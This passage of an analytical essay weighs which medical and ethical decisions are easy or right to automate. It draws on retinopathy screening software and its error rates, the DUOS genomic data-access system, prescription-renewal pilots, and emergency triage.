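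FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* (2018) limits the program to a narrow task, detecting more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. If the photographs are good enough, the program returns one of two results (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). Either it has detected more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or it has not and the patient should return for screening in 12 months. These restrictions are a large part of why the decision is easy to automate, because they exclude patients who already need a specialist's care and attach a fixed next step to each result.

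By mid-2026 three such systems had FDA clearance, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*: IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Innolitics' copies of two FDA records give accuracy figures. In *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc.* (2022), a later version of IDx-DR found 87.69% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.07% of those without it. In *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc.* (2022), AEYE-DS found 92.98% and correctly cleared 91.36%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 patients, assuming 100 of them have the disease.

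| System | Diseased patients referred | Diseased patients missed | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, version 2.3 | 88 | 12 | 89 |
| AEYE-DS | 93 | 7 | 78 |

"Healthy" here includes patients with mild retinopathy. About half of the patients either program refers would not have the disease it screens for. The figures come from different studies, so they don't prove that AEYE-DS is better. The true share of diseased patients that IDx-DR misses could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 18%.

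To meet its targets, AEYE-DS had to find more than 82% of the diseased patients and clear more than 87% of the others. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, a program that barely met those targets would miss almost 18 diseased patients and refer nearly 117 healthy ones. Somebody judged that acceptable for a decision that nobody would routinely check. The judgement is easier to defend for retinopathy than for a disease that kills within months, because most patients whose retinopathy is missed should get another test a year later.

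Automated insulin delivery predates automated eye screening. In 2016 the FDA approved a Medtronic pump that adjusts a patient's background insulin every few minutes using a glucose sensor. Patients still had to enter their meals because the sensor could not detect them in time. Errors are more dangerous than in eye screening, because a large overdose of insulin can kill within hours, but the pump receives a new reading every few minutes and can stop delivering insulin.

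European regulators have allowed more autonomy in radiology. In 2022 ChestLink, a program made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark for reporting chest X-rays that show no abnormality. It leaves the rest to radiologists. This task is harder than IDx-DR's because a normal chest X-ray report has to exclude dozens of diseases rather than one, including rare diseases with few training examples. A developer can make the program more cautious by having it clear fewer scans, but it then saves radiologists less work.

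Such programs can receive a European certificate even when people disagree about how to test them. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 studies and found complaints about overlapping laws and the lack of harmonised standards for medical AI. Some companies were using American guidance to prepare for European approval.

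Utah has begun testing software from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for some long-term medicines without a doctor approving each renewal. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, the plan was for doctors to check the first batch of renewals in each class of medicine. Bisson and colleagues recommend trials of this general kind, which they call regulatory sandboxes. Regulators let a program treat real patients for a limited time and monitor how it behaves.

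A much more ambitious proposal, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in early 2025, would recognise AI systems as practitioners eligible to prescribe. A first prescription is harder to automate than a renewal because the program has to make a diagnosis and compare treatments, and the patient has not yet said which side effects she would accept.

All four of these permissions are for decisions in the top half of the table, which broadly fits its order. They are weak evidence for that order, though, because regulators can approve only what companies submit, and companies build what they expect to sell. Some decisions may be easy to automate but have no applications because companies saw no profit in them.

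### Requests for genomic data

A decision with ethical content can become easy to automate, as in the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), software that helps committees decide who may use people's genetic data. Some participants consent to any research, while others allow research only on one disease.

DUOS turns these limits into codes from a shared vocabulary, the Data Use Ontology. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, count 18 terms in it. Five describe what people have permitted, such as general research or research on a particular disease, and 13 add conditions. Researchers describe their proposals with the same terms.

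The program then checks whether the proposal falls within the permission. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* explains that the terms form a hierarchy, in which medical research is a kind of general research. If participants have allowed research on diabetes, the program can approve a study of type 2 diabetes, because the vocabulary lists that as a kind of diabetes. It would reject a study of asthma. If the proposal concerned "metabolic health", which may have no matching code, a person would have to decide.

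In *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021), Cabili and colleagues tested the system on data held by the Broad Institute, an American research centre. They could code 118 of 123 sets of consent limits and all 52 research proposals. The program's decisions matched the human committee's in every case.

Perfect agreement on a test of this size does not rule out occasional disagreement. If the test amounted to 52 independent decisions, a program that disagreed with committees 5% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of matching them on all 52. Four committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) later tried the system to various extents, and NHGRI's *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS* reports 95% agreement between the automated and fully human reviews when committees tested it with new requests.

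The 95% figure does not distinguish the program's wrong approvals from its wrong refusals. The difference matters because a researcher can appeal a wrong refusal, but once a wrong approval has let her see the data, nobody can undo that.

Consent forms also have to fit the vocabulary. Lawson and colleagues examined 3,575 sets of limits in an NIH database and found that 93% fitted. Another 3% fitted partly, often because a form mentioned "health" as well as a disease. For example, the vocabulary had a code for brain disease but none for brain health. Of the 112 sets that did not fit at all, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, and 40 named a mixed group of disorders.

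Lawson and colleagues had no plans to add terms for these few cases, partly because some old forms contained logical errors that a program should not copy. They would rather researchers used the standard terms when first asking for consent. Otherwise someone must reinterpret a form after the participants have signed it, and may give it a meaning they never intended.

Hospitals could learn from this when they record advance refusals of treatment. If a patient writes "no heroic measures", a programmer has to guess whether she meant ventilation, dialysis or both. If a form asked about each treatment separately and a doctor explained each one, the patient would make those choices herself. She would still need space to write in her own words, because her wishes may not fit the boxes, just as "brain health" did not fit the vocabulary well.

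By December 2023, researchers could use DUOS to request data from AnVIL, an NIH cloud platform, but committees still made the final decisions. In August 2025, *Data Access Request (DAR) renewals and progress reports in DUOS* (Sliwa, 2025) announced a feature that saves committee members from searching for a researcher's earlier requests, though they still review and renew access. Lawson and colleagues planned to fully automate decisions in stages, starting with data whose participants had allowed general research. This is a sensible place to start because few proposals for such data could violate the participants' consent.

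Committee members have been less keen to give up control. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% of those surveyed about such software saw better record keeping as a benefit, and 71% saw more consistent reviews as one. But everyone interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* rejected full automation. Some said that a scientifically sound proposal can still raise concerns in the community that provided the data. For instance, a study of alcoholism in a small indigenous community might satisfy every code on the consent form and still embarrass people who never expected it. DUOS made it easy to decide whether participants had allowed a use, but that is only part of deciding whether the use is a good idea.

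### Whether easy cases need automating

Automating a decision that is easy for a specialist can still help patients who never see one. *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, reports that when the FDA authorised IDx-DR, its official Malvina Eydelman said about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. A program that advises hospitals to respect a capable adult's refusal helps less, because doctors already know to do that.

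Suppose 100 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy, and half of the 1,000 never see an eye doctor. If the disease is equally common in both groups, 50 people with it go undiagnosed. A program in family doctors' surgeries that reached half of the people who never see an eye doctor, and detected 88% of the disease among them, would identify about 22 of those 50. An eye specialist could easily read the same photographs, but the surgeries don't have one.

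The volume of requests is another reason to automate. Cabili and colleagues found that requests for data in the NIH database had grown exponentially since 2006, and they doubted that committees could keep reviewing all of them by hand. A committee that spends its meetings on simple requests has less time for a study that might harm a community. Automation frees that time only if the institution doesn't then cut the committee.

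Even a rule that every doctor knows can be worth automating when staff are in a hurry. The doctors who transfused Ms Pindo Mulla in Spain knew that patients can refuse treatment, but they needed someone or something to find the documents recording her refusal before the operation.

### Whether emergencies justify automating hard decisions

The opposite argument is that hospitals should automate some of the hardest decisions, because in a disaster nobody has time to make them well. Rahimzadeh and colleagues quote Meier and colleagues on "overwhelming emergency situations" in which staff face more moral decisions than people could make. Rahimzadeh and colleagues doubt that a program would make such situations fairer without human input and oversight.

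Meier and colleagues have a point about the alternative to automation, which is waiting for a doctor. Suppose 200 injured people arrive at a hospital where four doctors each need three minutes to assess a patient. The last patient waits two and a half hours for a decision and may die first. A rough decision from a program would be better for that patient than a careful human judgement that comes too late.

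The program would save less time than this suggests, because someone still has to measure each patient's pulse and blood pressure. If measuring takes two of the three minutes, a program that decides instantly cuts the longest wait only to 100 minutes. Past records are also least reliable in an emergency. The records used to train a program before 2020, for example, included no patients with COVID-19.

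Bisson and colleagues would require a person to step in before any irreversible action. That would include every withdrawal of life support from one patient to improve another's chance of survival, which they note doctors sometimes did during the pandemic. Waiting for a person would remove most of the speed that makes automation attractive in an emergency, and they do not say how to resolve this conflict.

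It is better for people to make the moral decision before the emergency. A public body could decide whether doctors may ever take a ventilator from one patient to give to another, as Germany's parliament did in its triage law. During the disaster, a program could apply the rule to the latest measurements while doctors treat patients and watch for unforeseen cases. Deciding early gives people time to argue about the rule, though it doesn't make the rule fair.

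### Easy to automate and right to automate

A decision is easy to automate if a program can make it reliably and people can check that it has. That does not mean a hospital should automate it. A hospital could easily text biopsy results to patients as soon as the pathologist signs them. The message would be accurate and quick, but many people would think a woman with incurable cancer should hear the news from someone who can answer her questions and sit with her.

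Predictions of a patient's wishes are often wrong and hard to check. Consulting a program could still be right for a patient like Mr T, who has no family or friends, if the alternative is a guess by a doctor who has never spoken to him.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues think programs should not replace human moral judgement in any setting, for both moral and technical reasons. Their own work on DUOS makes this position hard to hold without exceptions, because they expect committees to be able to automate decisions for selected inputs while people stay in control of the system. If participants have allowed any research and the proposal is research, a person seems to add little by approving each request, as long as she can inspect and stop the decisions. Their objection is more convincing when the value question is still open, because whoever decides must then give reasons to the people affected.

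Someone also has to be responsible for mistakes. Semedo and colleagues report a concern that developers often take responsibility for an algorithm but not for the medical task it performs. If a screening program clears a patient who then loses her sight, the developer might say that the program's error rate was as advertised, and the clinic might say that it followed the instructions. Bisson and colleagues want hospitals to record the name of a person who can question or reject a program's decisions, which helps only if that person has the time and authority to do so.

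Whether a decision should be automated can also depend on whether the program alerts a doctor or makes the final decision itself. For the bleeding patient, a hospital could reasonably let software block the release of blood and alert the doctor as soon as it finds a recorded refusal. The hospital should be much more reluctant to let the software make the final decision, because the document might belong to another patient with the same name, or the bleeding patient might have changed her mind in the ambulance.
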